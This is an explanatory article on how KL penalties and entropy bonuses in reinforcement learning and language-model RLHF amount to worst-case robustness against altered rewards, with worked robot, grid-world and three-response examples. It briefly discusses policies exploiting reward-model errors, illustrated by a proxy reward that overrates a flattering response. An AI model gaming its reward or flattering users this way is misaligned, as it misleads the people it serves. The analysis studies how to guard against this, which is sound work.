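# Entropy and KL penalties in reinforcement learning as protection against wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

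## Background: penalized policies, worst-case decisions and preference fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning whose textbook goal is to choose actions that maximize expected numerical reward. Many working methods modify this goal by adding a bonus for acting randomly or subtracting a penalty for departing from some fixed way of acting. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) lists the reasons researchers have given for these terms: they make optimization easier, connect reinforcement learning with probabilistic inference, and make the resulting behaviour robust when the rewards or the environment differ from what the designer assumed.

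Several of these methods are robust in a precise sense, because the behaviour that solves the modified problem also solves a worst-case problem in which an adversary alters the rewards or the environment. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a closely related criterion for people who must make decisions using a model they do not trust. Robustness also matters in practice because developers train language models with this kind of penalty, on a reward they know is imperfect.

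### States, actions, rewards and policies

A reinforcement-learning problem has a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. Its dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

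Suppose a delivery robot works in a warehouse. Its states are the places where it can stand, including a junction where three corridors lead to the loading bay. Its actions there are left, middle and right. The left corridor is the shortest, but a pallet blocks it one time in ten, and that probability is part of the dynamics. The robot earns 10 if it gets through on the left and 0 if the pallet stops it, so going left earns 9 on average. It always earns 7 in the middle corridor and 4 in the right corridor, which is slow. A robot that maximizes expected reward goes left every time.

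Entropy measures how spread out the choices of a policy are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

A robot that always goes left has entropy 0. One that picks evenly among the three corridors has entropy log 3, about 1.10, which is the most that three actions allow. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence (economists say relative entropy), compares the policy with a second, fixed policy, the reference policy π0:

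KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π0(a) )

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, under π, of log(π(a)/π0(a)), where a is the action taken. It is zero only when the two policies agree, and it is large when π often takes actions that π0 rarely takes. Suppose the robot's old controller went left 10 percent of the time, middle 30 percent and right 60 percent. Relative to that controller, always going right has a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.51, while always going left has a divergence of log 10, about 2.30. If the old controller had never gone left, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence from it.

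### The two objectives and their solution

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, adds the entropy of the policy to the expected reward. KL-penalized reinforcement learning subtracts the divergence from a reference. For a single decision the two objectives are:

E_π[r] + τ·H(π)

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0)

The policy coefficient τ sets the weight of the extra term. (Authors also write it as α, β or 1/β; the formulas below all use τ.) The second objective has an exact solution, for which Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof. Start from the candidate

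π̂(a) = π0(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(r/τ)]

This policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential in the reward, and divides by Z so that they again add up to one. Now measure how far an arbitrary policy π is from π̂. Writing out the logarithm of π̂ gives

KL(π‖π̂) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[r]/τ + log Z

and multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) = τ log Z − τ·KL(π‖π̂)

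The left side is the objective. On the right, τ log Z does not depend on π, and the last term is negative except at π = π̂, where it is zero. So π̂ is the unique best policy, and the best value is τ log E_π0[exp(r/τ)]. People call this exponential tilting and write the result as π ∝ π0·exp(r/τ).

With τ = 2 and the old controller as reference, the tilted policy sends the robot left 38.5 percent of the time, middle 42.5 percent and right 19.0 percent. The middle corridor is the most likely, even though left has the highest reward, because the old controller rarely went left. The tilted policy's objective value is about 6.3. Always going left would give a reward of 9 minus a penalty of 2 × 2.30, or about 4.4, and keeping the old controller would give 5.4 with no penalty.

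As τ goes to infinity, the policy returns to π0 and the value approaches the average reward under π0. At τ = 50 the robot's policy is already close to π0, with probabilities of 11, 31 and 58 percent. As τ goes to 0, the policy concentrates on the best action among those that π0 takes with positive probability, and the value approaches that action's reward. At τ = 0.2 the robot goes left more than 99.9 percent of the time. An action that π0 never takes has probability zero at every τ. Schulman and colleagues also point out that rescaling the rewards can absorb τ, since the solution depends only on the ratio r/τ. A coefficient of 2 is therefore a heavy penalty when rewards differ by tenths but a very light one when they differ by hundreds.

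The entropy bonus is nearly a special case of the KL penalty. If there are k actions and the reference is uniform, every π0(a) equals 1/k, and the definition of the divergence reduces to

KL(π‖uniform) = log k − H(π)

The KL-penalized objective is then the entropy objective minus τ log k, which is the same for every policy, so both objectives have the same optimal policy. For the robot at τ = 2, that policy chooses left roughly 69 percent of the time, middle 25 percent and right 6 percent. The optimal values, however, are 9.74 with the entropy bonus and 7.55 with the KL penalty, a gap of 2 log 3. The first value is higher than the best possible average reward, 9, because it includes the entropy bonus. The difference doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it matters if the value is read as a guarantee about reward.

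Over many steps, the same formulas apply in each state, except that the best policy tilts π0 by each action's long-run value, including later penalties, instead of its immediate reward. Schulman and colleagues define the penalized return as the discounted sum of r − τ·KL over all steps. If every state has k actions and the process never ends, the value with an entropy bonus exceeds the value with a KL penalty to a uniform reference by τ log k / (1 − γ), which is still a constant. If some states offer more actions than others, or if the policy influences when an episode ends, the gap depends on the policy, and the bonus and the penalty can then favour different policies.

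### Worst cases: a hard limit or a price

A max-min problem is a game between a decision maker and an adversary. The decision maker chooses first. The adversary sees the choice and then picks, from a set of permitted alternatives, whichever does the most damage:

maximize over π the minimum over m in M of V(π, m)

Here V(π, m) is the return of policy π if m is true, and M is the robust set. Choosing a policy against an imagined adversary guarantees a return of at least the max-min value, whichever member of M is true. The members of M may be rewards or dynamics, and Brekelmans and colleagues interpret the KL-penalized objective itself as a game over altered rewards.

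Suppose the robot's designer suspects that the pallet is there more often than one time in ten, and considers any probability up to 0.4. The adversary picks 0.4, which makes the left corridor worth 6, so the designer sends the robot through the middle. If the limit is 0.2 instead, the left corridor is worth 8 in the worst case and the designer chooses it. The decision depends on where the designer sets the limit, because the adversary can pick any probability up to it without penalty and none above it.

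The alternative is to leave the adversary free to choose any model and to charge for distortion. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences do this. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, state the criterion in one line. With f for a decision, u for the utility of its outcome and q for the decision maker's reference model, it is

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ·KL(p‖q) }

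The decision maker prefers the f with the highest V(f). The adversary coefficient θ is the penalty per unit of KL for replacing q with another model p. The penalty has a plus sign because the adversary minimizes the total, and a model far from q would add too much to the total for the adversary to gain by choosing it. A low θ penalizes distortion only slightly, so Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues treat θ as an index of the fear of misspecification, with lower values for greater fear.

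The tilting argument solves this problem too, with the signs reversed. The worst model is p ∝ q·exp(−u/θ), which shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and the value is −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)]. At θ = 5 the adversary raises the chance of a pallet from 0.10 to 0.45. After adding back the penalty for that distortion, the left corridor is worth about 7.5, still more than the certain 7 of the middle corridor. At θ = 3 the adversary raises the chance to 0.76, and the left corridor is worth about 6.1, less than the middle one. As θ goes to infinity the criterion approaches ordinary expected utility, as *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes, and the value of the left corridor returns to 9. As θ goes to 0, the value approaches that of the worst outcome q allows.

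Readers can easily confuse p, which describes a world that an adversary has distorted, with the KL-penalized policy π, which the agent chooses.

The criterion is meant for a decision maker who, as Hansen and Sargent put it in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, "distrusts" the specification of the model and so wants a rule that works well across the models surrounding it. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* requires these alternatives to be statistically close to the reference model and enforces this with a penalty proportional to relative entropy. The restriction makes sense because data would soon have exposed a badly wrong model, whereas a slightly wrong one can go undetected for a long time. To judge how much robustness is plausible, Hansen and Sargent propose using detection error probabilities, which measure how often someone with a limited sample would mistake one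 model for the other. In his slides, Sargent (2019) calls the adversary the decision maker's "malevolent alter ego", and θ is the penalty it faces for distorting probabilities. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes the criterion as standard in macroeconomics and finance and credits Tomasz Strzalecki with its axioms, published in 2011.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues put hard limits and penalties in one family, in which every model has a penalty. A hard robust set is the case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for that case in 1989. When the hard limit is on KL divergence, θ reappears as its Lagrange multiplier, the amount by which the worst case would get worse for each extra unit of divergence allowed. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* describes the limit and penalty versions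 as observationally equivalent, meaning that a person's choices do not reveal which one that person follows. The two are still different preferences because they rank whole streams of consumption differently.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) observes that multiplier preferences, which use a KL penalty, treat all errors alike because only a model's divergence from the reference counts. This suits someone with no view about which part of the model is likely to fail. For someone who has such a view, the paper combines the penalty with a hard constraint that excludes some errors outright, and the penalty applies to the rest.

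### Fine-tuning language models on human preferences

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) describes a language model as a policy that receives a prompt and produces a response, which a reward function then scores. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so the one-step formulas above apply to each prompt. One can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence for the response is the sum of one contribution per token.

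*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the three steps that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. Developers first train a general language model on demonstrations of good responses. The resulting model is both the starting point for later training and the reference policy π0.

Next they collect comparisons. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that its scores predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

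P(first response preferred) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that people choose the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses how little the comparisons pin down. They fix only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no prediction. (It leaves the tilted policy alone as well, because the constant cancels against Z.) And for responses unlike any in the data, the score is an extrapolation. It is a proxy reward r for the true reward r*, the one that the developers wanted.

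In the third step they train the model to maximize the proxy reward with a KL penalty:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − τ·E[ KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x)) ]

The first average is over prompts and the model's responses, and the second is over prompts. The solution is again π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ), normalized separately for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives it by the same argument as Schulman and colleagues. Solving this formula for the reward gives τ log(π̂/π0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains, a developer can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

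Developers cannot compute the tilted policy for a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible responses. They instead sample responses and adjust the model step by step. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states that many common algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. Algorithms also differ in where they apply the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the standard method subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO, an algorithm that became popular for training on mathematics, usually adds it to the training loss. A theorem about the exact optimum of the objective therefore applies to a trained model only as far as training gets close to that optimum.

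The usual justification for the penalty is informal. Bista writes that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Zhao explains that the penalty guards against this by keeping the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are somewhat reliable. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) attributes to Ziegler and colleagues (2019) the more modest concern that a model may produce nonsense if it strays too far from the original. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the penalty keeps responses varied and makes the optimization problem well-posed. Both benefits follow from the tilting formula, which spreads probability over many responses and gives exactly one optimum.

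Protection against reward errors is harder to show. Staying near π0 helps if the reward model is accurate there, but the informal account doesn't specify how large an error the penalty can tolerate, or on which responses. It also gives no rule for setting τ. Bista lists KL regularization among the limitations of RLHF for this reason, calling it a heuristic whose right strength depends on the problem.

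Some developers now omit the penalty when they train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, drops it on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also scores answers by a fixed rule for correctness instead of a learned reward model. However, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on its own task easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this.

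## How a KL penalty becomes a worst case over rewards

Subtracting a KL penalty from the expected reward gives the same number as letting an adversary alter the rewards, within limits, and then averaging what is left. Let Δ(a) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of action a, so that a negative Δ(a) raises the reward. For a single decision, the identity is

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], subject to E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1

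It holds for every policy, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective also has the best worst case. Brekelmans and colleagues use convex duality to prove it for the KL penalty and a wider family of penalties. Proving the KL case alone takes little more than single-variable calculus.

### From a penalty to a price

Convex duality describes a convex function by its tangent lines instead of its values. The convex conjugate of a function f is

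f*(s) = max over x of { s·x − f(x) }

This is the greatest height by which the line s·x rises above f. If f is convex and meets a mild continuity condition, conjugating twice gives f back:

f(x) = max over s of { s·x − f*(s) }

One can therefore rewrite a convex penalty as a maximization over a new variable s. For the KL penalty, s is the change in reward.

Take a single action, to which the policy gives probability x and the reference gives probability b. Write its share of the penalty as

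f(x) = τ·( x log(x/b) − x + b )

The terms −x + b make the algebra tidier and do no harm, because they add up to zero over all the actions. To find the conjugate, set the derivative of s·x − f(x) to zero. This gives s = τ log(x/b), or x = b·exp(s/τ), and substituting it back gives

f*(s) = τ·b·( exp(s/τ) − 1 )

Now conjugate again, write Δ(a) for s, and add up the actions:

τ·KL(π‖π0) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − τ·( E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] − 1 ) }

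Subtracting this from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + τ·( E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] − 1 ) }

On the right side, the adversary may choose any Δ, but the second term is added to the total it is trying to minimize. This term grows exponentially with the size of a reward reduction, and it is larger for actions the reference policy takes more often. At τ = 1, lowering an action's reward by one point adds 1.55 to the term if the action has reference probability 0.90, but only 0.017 if it has reference probability 0.01.

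### From a price to a fixed set

The price can also be negative, since the adversary gets a rebate for raising rewards. To find its best choice against a given policy, differentiate with respect to each Δ(a). The result is π(a) = π0(a)·exp(Δ(a)/τ), so the worst perturbation is

Δ(a) = τ·log( π(a) / π0(a) )

The adversary lowers the reward of every action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of every action that the policy takes less often. For this Δ, the average of exp(Δ/τ) under π0 is the sum of the probabilities π(a), which is 1, so the adversary's penalty is zero.

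Suppose we now remove the term τ log E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] from the adversary's objective and instead allow only perturbations Δ for which this term is zero or less, which means E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1. For any such Δ, the average altered reward E_π[r − Δ] is at least as large as the same average plus the removed term, and that sum is never below the penalized objective. The worst perturbation makes the term zero, so its average altered reward equals the penalized objective. The minimum over the restricted set is therefore the penalized objective, which proves the identity.

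The condition contains π0 and τ but not π, so the set is the same for every policy. Brekelmans and colleagues put a subscript π on their symbol for the set, but π does not appear in their formula for the KL case. If the set depended on the policy, the identity would be almost trivial. By the definition of KL divergence, the penalized objective is the average under π of r − τ log(π/π0), so it is automatically the worst case over a set that holds only this altered reward. But that reward is different for every policy, so comparing two policies would mean scoring them on different rewards.

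With a fixed set, a designer can specify all the permitted rewards before choosing a policy. Maximizing the penalized objective is then an ordinary max-min problem in which the robust set M consists of these rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues contrast their set with one that Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) associate with the same penalty, a box with the worst perturbation at its corner. The box leads to the same penalized objective, but it is smaller, and its corner moves whenever the policy changes.

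### Which rewards are in the set

The set contains the original reward, because Δ = 0 meets the condition with equality. It also contains any reward that is higher for some actions and lower for none. It excludes any reward that is lower by the same amount c for every action, because exp(c/τ) is greater than 1.

More generally, the adversary has to offset every reduction with an increase elsewhere. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(Δ/τ) under π0 is at least the exponential of the average of Δ/τ. If the average of exp(Δ/τ) is at most 1, the average of Δ is therefore at most zero. This means an altered reward in the set gives the reference policy at least as much, on average, as the original reward did, so the adversary can lower the average reward only for policies that differ from the reference.

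The adversary also cannot lower the reward of any action a by more than τ log(1/π0(a)), however much it raises the other rewards. At τ = 1, this limit is about 0.1 for an action with reference probability 0.90 and about 4.6 for one with reference probability 0.01. There is no limit for an action that π0 never takes, which agrees with the infinite KL divergence of any policy that uses such an action.

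The set grows with τ. When τ is very large, exp(Δ/τ) is close to 1 + Δ/τ, so the condition is roughly that the average of Δ under π0 is at most zero. The adversary can then move reward from one action to another at a rate fixed by their reference probabilities. When τ is close to zero, the adversary can hardly lower the reward of any action π0 takes.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a language model has three possible responses to a prompt: a plain answer, a detailed answer and a flattering one. The reference model assigns them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. Take τ = 1.

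The normalizing constant is Z = 0.90 + 0.09·e + 0.01·e³ ≈ 1.3455. Dividing the tilted probabilities by Z gives the penalized policy, and comparing that policy with the reference gives the worst perturbation.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Penalized policy | Worst Δ | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0 | 0.669 | −0.297 | 0.297 |
| Detailed | 0.09 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.703 | 0.297 |
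| Flattering | 0.01 | 3 | 0.149 | 2.703 | 0.297 |

The policy's average proxy reward is 0.182 × 1 + 0.149 × 3, or about 0.630. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.333, so the penalized value is 0.297, which equals τ log Z, as the tilting formula requires. The adversary subtracts 2.7 points from the reward for the flattering response, which the policy gives fifteen times as often as the reference does. It offsets this by adding 0.3 points to the reward for the plain answer, a small change that counts for a lot because the reference gives that answer so often.

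Other policies have lower worst-case rewards. The reference policy has no divergence from itself, so its worst case is its average proxy reward, 0.12. A policy that picks evenly among the three responses has an average proxy reward of 1.33 and a divergence of 1.27, so its worst case is 0.06. Always giving the flattering response earns 3 points from the reward model, but the adversary can take 4.6 points off that response if it raises the other two rewards without limit, so the worst case is about −1.6.

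### Why every action ends up with the same reward

In the example, the altered reward is 0.297 for all three responses. Taking logarithms in the tilting formula gives

τ·log( π(a)/π0(a) ) = r(a) − τ log Z

and subtracting this perturbation from r(a) leaves τ log Z, whatever the action.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Once the adversary has fixed Δ, the agent maximizes the altered reward r − Δ with no penalty, so a best reply puts probability only on the actions where that reward is highest. The penalized policy gives some probability to every action that the reference takes, so it can be a best reply only if all those actions have the same altered reward.

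*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves by contradiction that all actions have the same altered reward. It first shows that the value of the game is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first. If one action had a lower altered reward than the others, the agent would never take it. Raising that action's reward would then reduce the adversary's penalty without increasing the agent's expected reward, so the adversary would raise it without limit. The action would become the best one, which contradicts the assumption that it was worse.

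Every policy earns 0.297 against this particular Δ, but the agent's choice of policy still matters. If the agent switched to always flattering, the adversary could switch to a more damaging Δ, and the agent's worst case would fall to −1.6. Similarly, in rock–paper–scissors, every move does equally well against an opponent who plays each move equally often, but a player who always chooses rock can be beaten by an opponent who switches to paper. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, use this game to explain why a random policy is harder to exploit than a deterministic one.

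The worst-case altered rewards are equal only for the optimal policy. Against the evenly mixed policy in the three-response example, they are 0.99, −0.31 and −0.51. The agent would gain by moving probability to the plain answer, so the even mix is not an equilibrium strategy. Brekelmans and colleagues plot the altered rewards for an optimal and a suboptimal policy in a single decision, and only the optimal policy's are equal. They use this equality to test whether training has reached the optimum.

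They also plot the set for a choice between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. Each point is a pair of altered rewards, and the set is the region above a curved boundary. The worst case lies where the boundary crosses the diagonal, because the two altered rewards are equal at the optimum. The slope of the boundary at that point is minus the ratio of the policy's two action probabilities. With a uniform reference and τ = 10, the boundary is almost straight and the policy is close to an even split. The adversary lowers the better action's reward by 0.149 and raises the other's by 0.151. At τ = 0.1, the policy chooses the better action 95 percent of the time, and the adversary can lower that action's reward by only 0.064 while raising the other's by 0.236.

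### What the guarantee covers

The identity gives every policy a floor under its average reward:

E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − τ·KL(π‖π0), for every r′ = r − Δ with E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)] ≤ 1

For every reward in the set, the policy earns at least its penalized value under the original reward. This lower bound is tight because the set includes the worst perturbation, under which the policy earns exactly that value. The bound holds for any policy π, which is useful for language models because training only approximates the optimum. A developer can estimate the bound for whatever model training produced by estimating its average proxy reward and subtracting τ times its estimated KL divergence. The optimal policy has the highest lower bound that any policy can have for this set.

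Brekelmans and colleagues call this property a form of zero-shot generalization, meaning the policy keeps a certain level of performance on a new reward without further training. They claim robustness only in the sense of this inequality.

If r′ is the true reward r*, the guarantee holds when the reward model's error, r − r*, meets the condition. Suppose the flattering response in the example is really worth 0, so the reward model overrates it by 3 points. If the other two scores are right, the average of exp(Δ/τ) under π0 is 1.19, which puts the true reward outside the set, and the policy earns 0.182, below the floor of 0.297. If the reward model also underrates the plain answer by a quarter of a point, the average falls to 0.992, so the true reward is in the set, and the policy earns 0.349. The guarantee can therefore cover a large overestimate of a rare response if the reward model slightly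 underrates a common one.

The condition is sufficient for the guarantee to hold for a particular policy, but not necessary. If the flattering response were overrated by 2 points instead of 3 and the other scores were right, the average would be 1.06, which breaks the condition, yet the penalized policy would still earn 0.331. But the set cannot be larger if the guarantee is to hold for all policies, because for every Δ that breaks the condition, the policy proportional to π0·exp(Δ/τ) earns less than its penalized value.

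The guarantee also doesn't establish how the penalized policy compares with others under the true reward. In the case where the penalized policy earns 0.349, always giving the detailed answer would earn 1. If the true reward is the worst one in the set, every policy earns 0.297, including the reference policy that training started from, so the guarantee does not imply that training has improved the model.

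### How the result developed

The game behind the identity is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, studied problems of prediction. Eysenbach and Levine restate their result for log-loss as

max over p of H(p) = max over p of min over q of E_p[ −log q(x) ]

One player chooses a distribution p and draws an outcome x from it. The other announces a forecast q and loses −log q(x), which is large if q gave x a low probability. If the second player knows p, the best forecast is p itself, and the average loss is then the entropy of p. The first player wants this loss to be high, so they choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the uniform one.

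The same forecasting game applies to the KL set. Take any Δ that meets the condition with equality, and define q(a) = π0(a)·exp(Δ(a)/τ). Then q sums to one, so it is a policy, and Δ equals τ log(q/π0). An adversary that picks a perturbation on the boundary of the set is in effect forecasting what the agent will do. It lowers the reward of each action that it expects the agent to take more often than the reference policy would. The most damaging forecast is the accurate one, q = π, which gives the worst perturbation again.

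Ortega and Lee derived an imaginary adversary from the KL-penalized objective for a single decision. They were studying bounded rationality, the theory of agents that cannot examine every option. In their account, the agent starts from a prior policy and improves it until its resources run out, and the KL term measures the cost of processing information. They obtained the adversary by taking the convex conjugate of this term. They argue that this explains random behaviour, because an agent that only maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, whereas one that faces such an adversary does.

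Their adversary can choose any perturbation Δ but incurs a penalty of E_π0[exp(Δ/τ)], without the factor τ used above. Their worst perturbation is therefore τ log(π/π0) plus a constant, τ log τ. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it shifts all the altered rewards by the same amount, so their average no longer equals the KL-penalized value unless τ = 1. Including the factor τ avoids this shift and allows the adversary's penalty to be exactly zero at the worst perturbation.

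Eysenbach and Levine extended the argument to problems with many steps, for policies trained with an entropy bonus. Their proof is short. They use the log-loss result to replace the entropy by the minimum over q of the average of −log q, and then move this term into the reward. At τ = 1 the altered rewards have the form r − log q, where q is any policy. They also derive the floor on the policy's return for every reward of this form. (The entropy version has a different robust set from the KL version, even when the reference is uniform.)

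The theorem was tested on ten small problems in which an agent repeatedly chose among five options with noisy rewards. Each method was scored by its policy's average reward after an adversary had picked the worst reward in the robust set. MaxEnt RL converged to the best possible score. Fictitious play, an older method for two-player games in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, failed when it was given only the reward of the option it had chosen. A version given the rewards of all five options did about as well as MaxEnt RL. The adversary chose its rewards from the set the theorem describes, so the experiment confirms the mathematics and shows that the worst-case problem is not trivial to solve directly. It does not measure how often a real reward error falls within that set.

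Brekelmans and colleagues converted the adversary's penalty for changing rewards into a set of allowed changes. Their result holds for a general reference policy, so it covers the fine-tuning of language models. They also derived the worst-case reward change for any policy, optimal or not, and showed that the worst-case rewards make the optimal policy's actions equally valuable in problems with many steps, as they do in single decisions.

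### The adversary in a grid world

In a problem with many steps, the condition on Δ applies in each state separately:

Σ π0(a|s)·exp(Δ(a,s)/τ) ≤ 1, for every state s, with the sum over actions a

The adversary cannot offset a reward reduction in one state with an increase in another. The worst perturbation is still τ log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)). For the optimal policy, this equals the action's advantage, the amount by which its long-run value exceeds the state's value. Under this perturbation, the actions therefore tie in long-run value.

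Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. It earns 5 points for picking up a pill, loses 1 point for stepping in water, and gets nothing otherwise. They trained the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and an entropy bonus at three strengths, and analysed the resulting policies as if the bonus were a KL penalty with a uniform reference. They coloured each move in each state by its worst-case reward perturbation.

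In the square just left of the goal, the agent should clearly move right. With the two larger values of τ, the adversary lowers the reward for that move and raises the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. Sometimes stepping the wrong way here would look careless if the rewards were certain to be right, but it is a sensible hedge against an adversary that can change them. With the smallest τ, the adversary is weak and the agent's behaviour is almost deterministic. By the formula, with four moves and a uniform reference, the adversary can lower the reward for any one move by at most τ log 4, or about 1.4τ, so its power to lower rewards shrinks in proportion to τ.

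The colours come from applying the formula to the trained policies. They show what each policy hedges against, but not how well it performs if the rewards change after training.

A larger τ lets the policy withstand a stronger adversary but lowers the value of its penalized objective, as Brekelmans and colleagues also point out. In the three-response example, at τ = 5, the adversary takes 2.86 points off the flattering response, and the floor is 0.14. At τ = 1, the reduction is 2.70 and the floor is 0.30. At τ = 0.2, the reduction is only 0.92 and the floor is 2.08.

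The floor is higher at τ = 0.2, but it covers far fewer reward errors, so it isn't better protection. At this setting, the policy gives the flattering response more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the true reward is 0 for that response and 0.25 for the plain answer, the policy gets almost no reward, even though its floor is above 2, because the floor doesn't cover this error. The policy trained with τ = 1 has a lower floor that does cover it, and gets 0.349 under the same true rewards.

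## Why an entropy bonus and a KL penalty protect against different rewards

When every state offers the same k actions, an entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. But the bonus has its own robustness theorem, whose robust set seems to contain only rewards that are better than the training reward, and it contains fewer of them as the bonus grows. Both of these odd properties come from the constant τ log k by which the two objectives differ.

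### The theorem for the entropy bonus

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider an agent that maximizes its total reward plus the entropy of its policy in each state it visits, with τ = 1. They assume that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. Their reward theorem equates this objective with a worst case:

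min over r′ in R(π) of E_π[ Σ r′(s,a) ] = E_π[ Σ ( r(s,a) + H(π(·|s)) ) ]

The sums run over the steps of an episode. The robust set is

R(π) = { r − Δ : E_π[ Σ log Σₐ exp(Δ(s,a)) ] ≤ ε }

where the inner sum runs over all the actions in a state, and ε is the adversary's budget. For continuous actions the inner sum becomes an integral.

The proof uses a duality argument like the one for the KL case. In each state, the adversary chooses Δ to minimize E_π[−Δ] + log Σ exp(Δ). The minimum is the entropy H(π), and one solution is Δ = log π, which gives r − log π as a worst-case reward.

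This argument finds the worst perturbation but does not determine ε, and the theorem asserts only that some positive ε exists. The equality holds only when ε = 0. If the adversary adds a constant c to Δ for every action in a state, the log-sum rises by c and the agent's reward in that state falls by c. Raising the budget from 0 to ε therefore lowers the worst case by exactly ε. The reward r − log π corresponds to Δ = log π, whose log-sum is 0 because the action probabilities add up to 1.

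The set depends on the policy, since the condition averages over the states that π visits. The adversary can look at where the agent goes and concentrate its changes there. For their worked examples, Eysenbach and Levine use a smaller set that applies an equal share of the budget in every state, which removes this dependence. In a single decision there is only one state anyway, and with ε = 0 and a general τ the condition is

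Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

Call the rewards that meet it the entropy set. The KL set has the same form, except that π0(a) multiplies each exponential.

### Two actions worth 2 and 1

In both of their papers, Eysenbach and Levine use the example of a choice between an action worth 2 and an action worth 1. With τ = 1, the policy takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + e), or 0.731. Its average reward is 1.731 and its entropy is 0.582, so the objective with an entropy bonus is 2.313. The objective with a KL penalty to the uniform policy is lower by log 2, which makes it 1.620. The worst perturbation is log π for the bonus and log(2π) for the penalty, where π is the policy's probability of taking the action.

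| | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Worst Δ, entropy bonus | −0.313 | −1.313 |
| Altered reward, entropy bonus | 2.313 | 2.313 |
| Worst Δ, KL penalty | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| Altered reward, KL penalty | 1.620 | 1.620 |

In both cases the altered rewards are equal, as they must be at the optimum. Under the KL penalty, the adversary lowers the better reward and raises the worse one. Under the entropy bonus, it raises both, which is surprising for an adversary.

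Exponentials are positive, so if they add up to at most 1, each is below 1 and every Δ(a) is negative. Eysenbach and Levine describe their robust set as the rewards that are not too much smaller than the original, but with discrete actions and ε = 0, none of the rewards can be smaller at all. They had flagged as an important caveat in their 2019 paper that the rewards in the set are individually "easier" than the original.

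The original reward is outside the set, because Δ = 0 makes the sum equal to k, the number of actions. A guarantee of 2.313 would be false for it, since neither action has a reward above 2 and the policy's expected reward is 1.731. The KL floor of 1.620 does hold for the original reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues object that an entropy-regularized policy is then "robust" only to increases in reward, whereas a useful guarantee should cover at least some decreases. They also prefer the KL value as a summary of how good a state is. It is at most the best available reward, and at least that reward plus τ log π0 of the action that earns it. In the example these limits are 2 and 1.307.

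### Continuous actions

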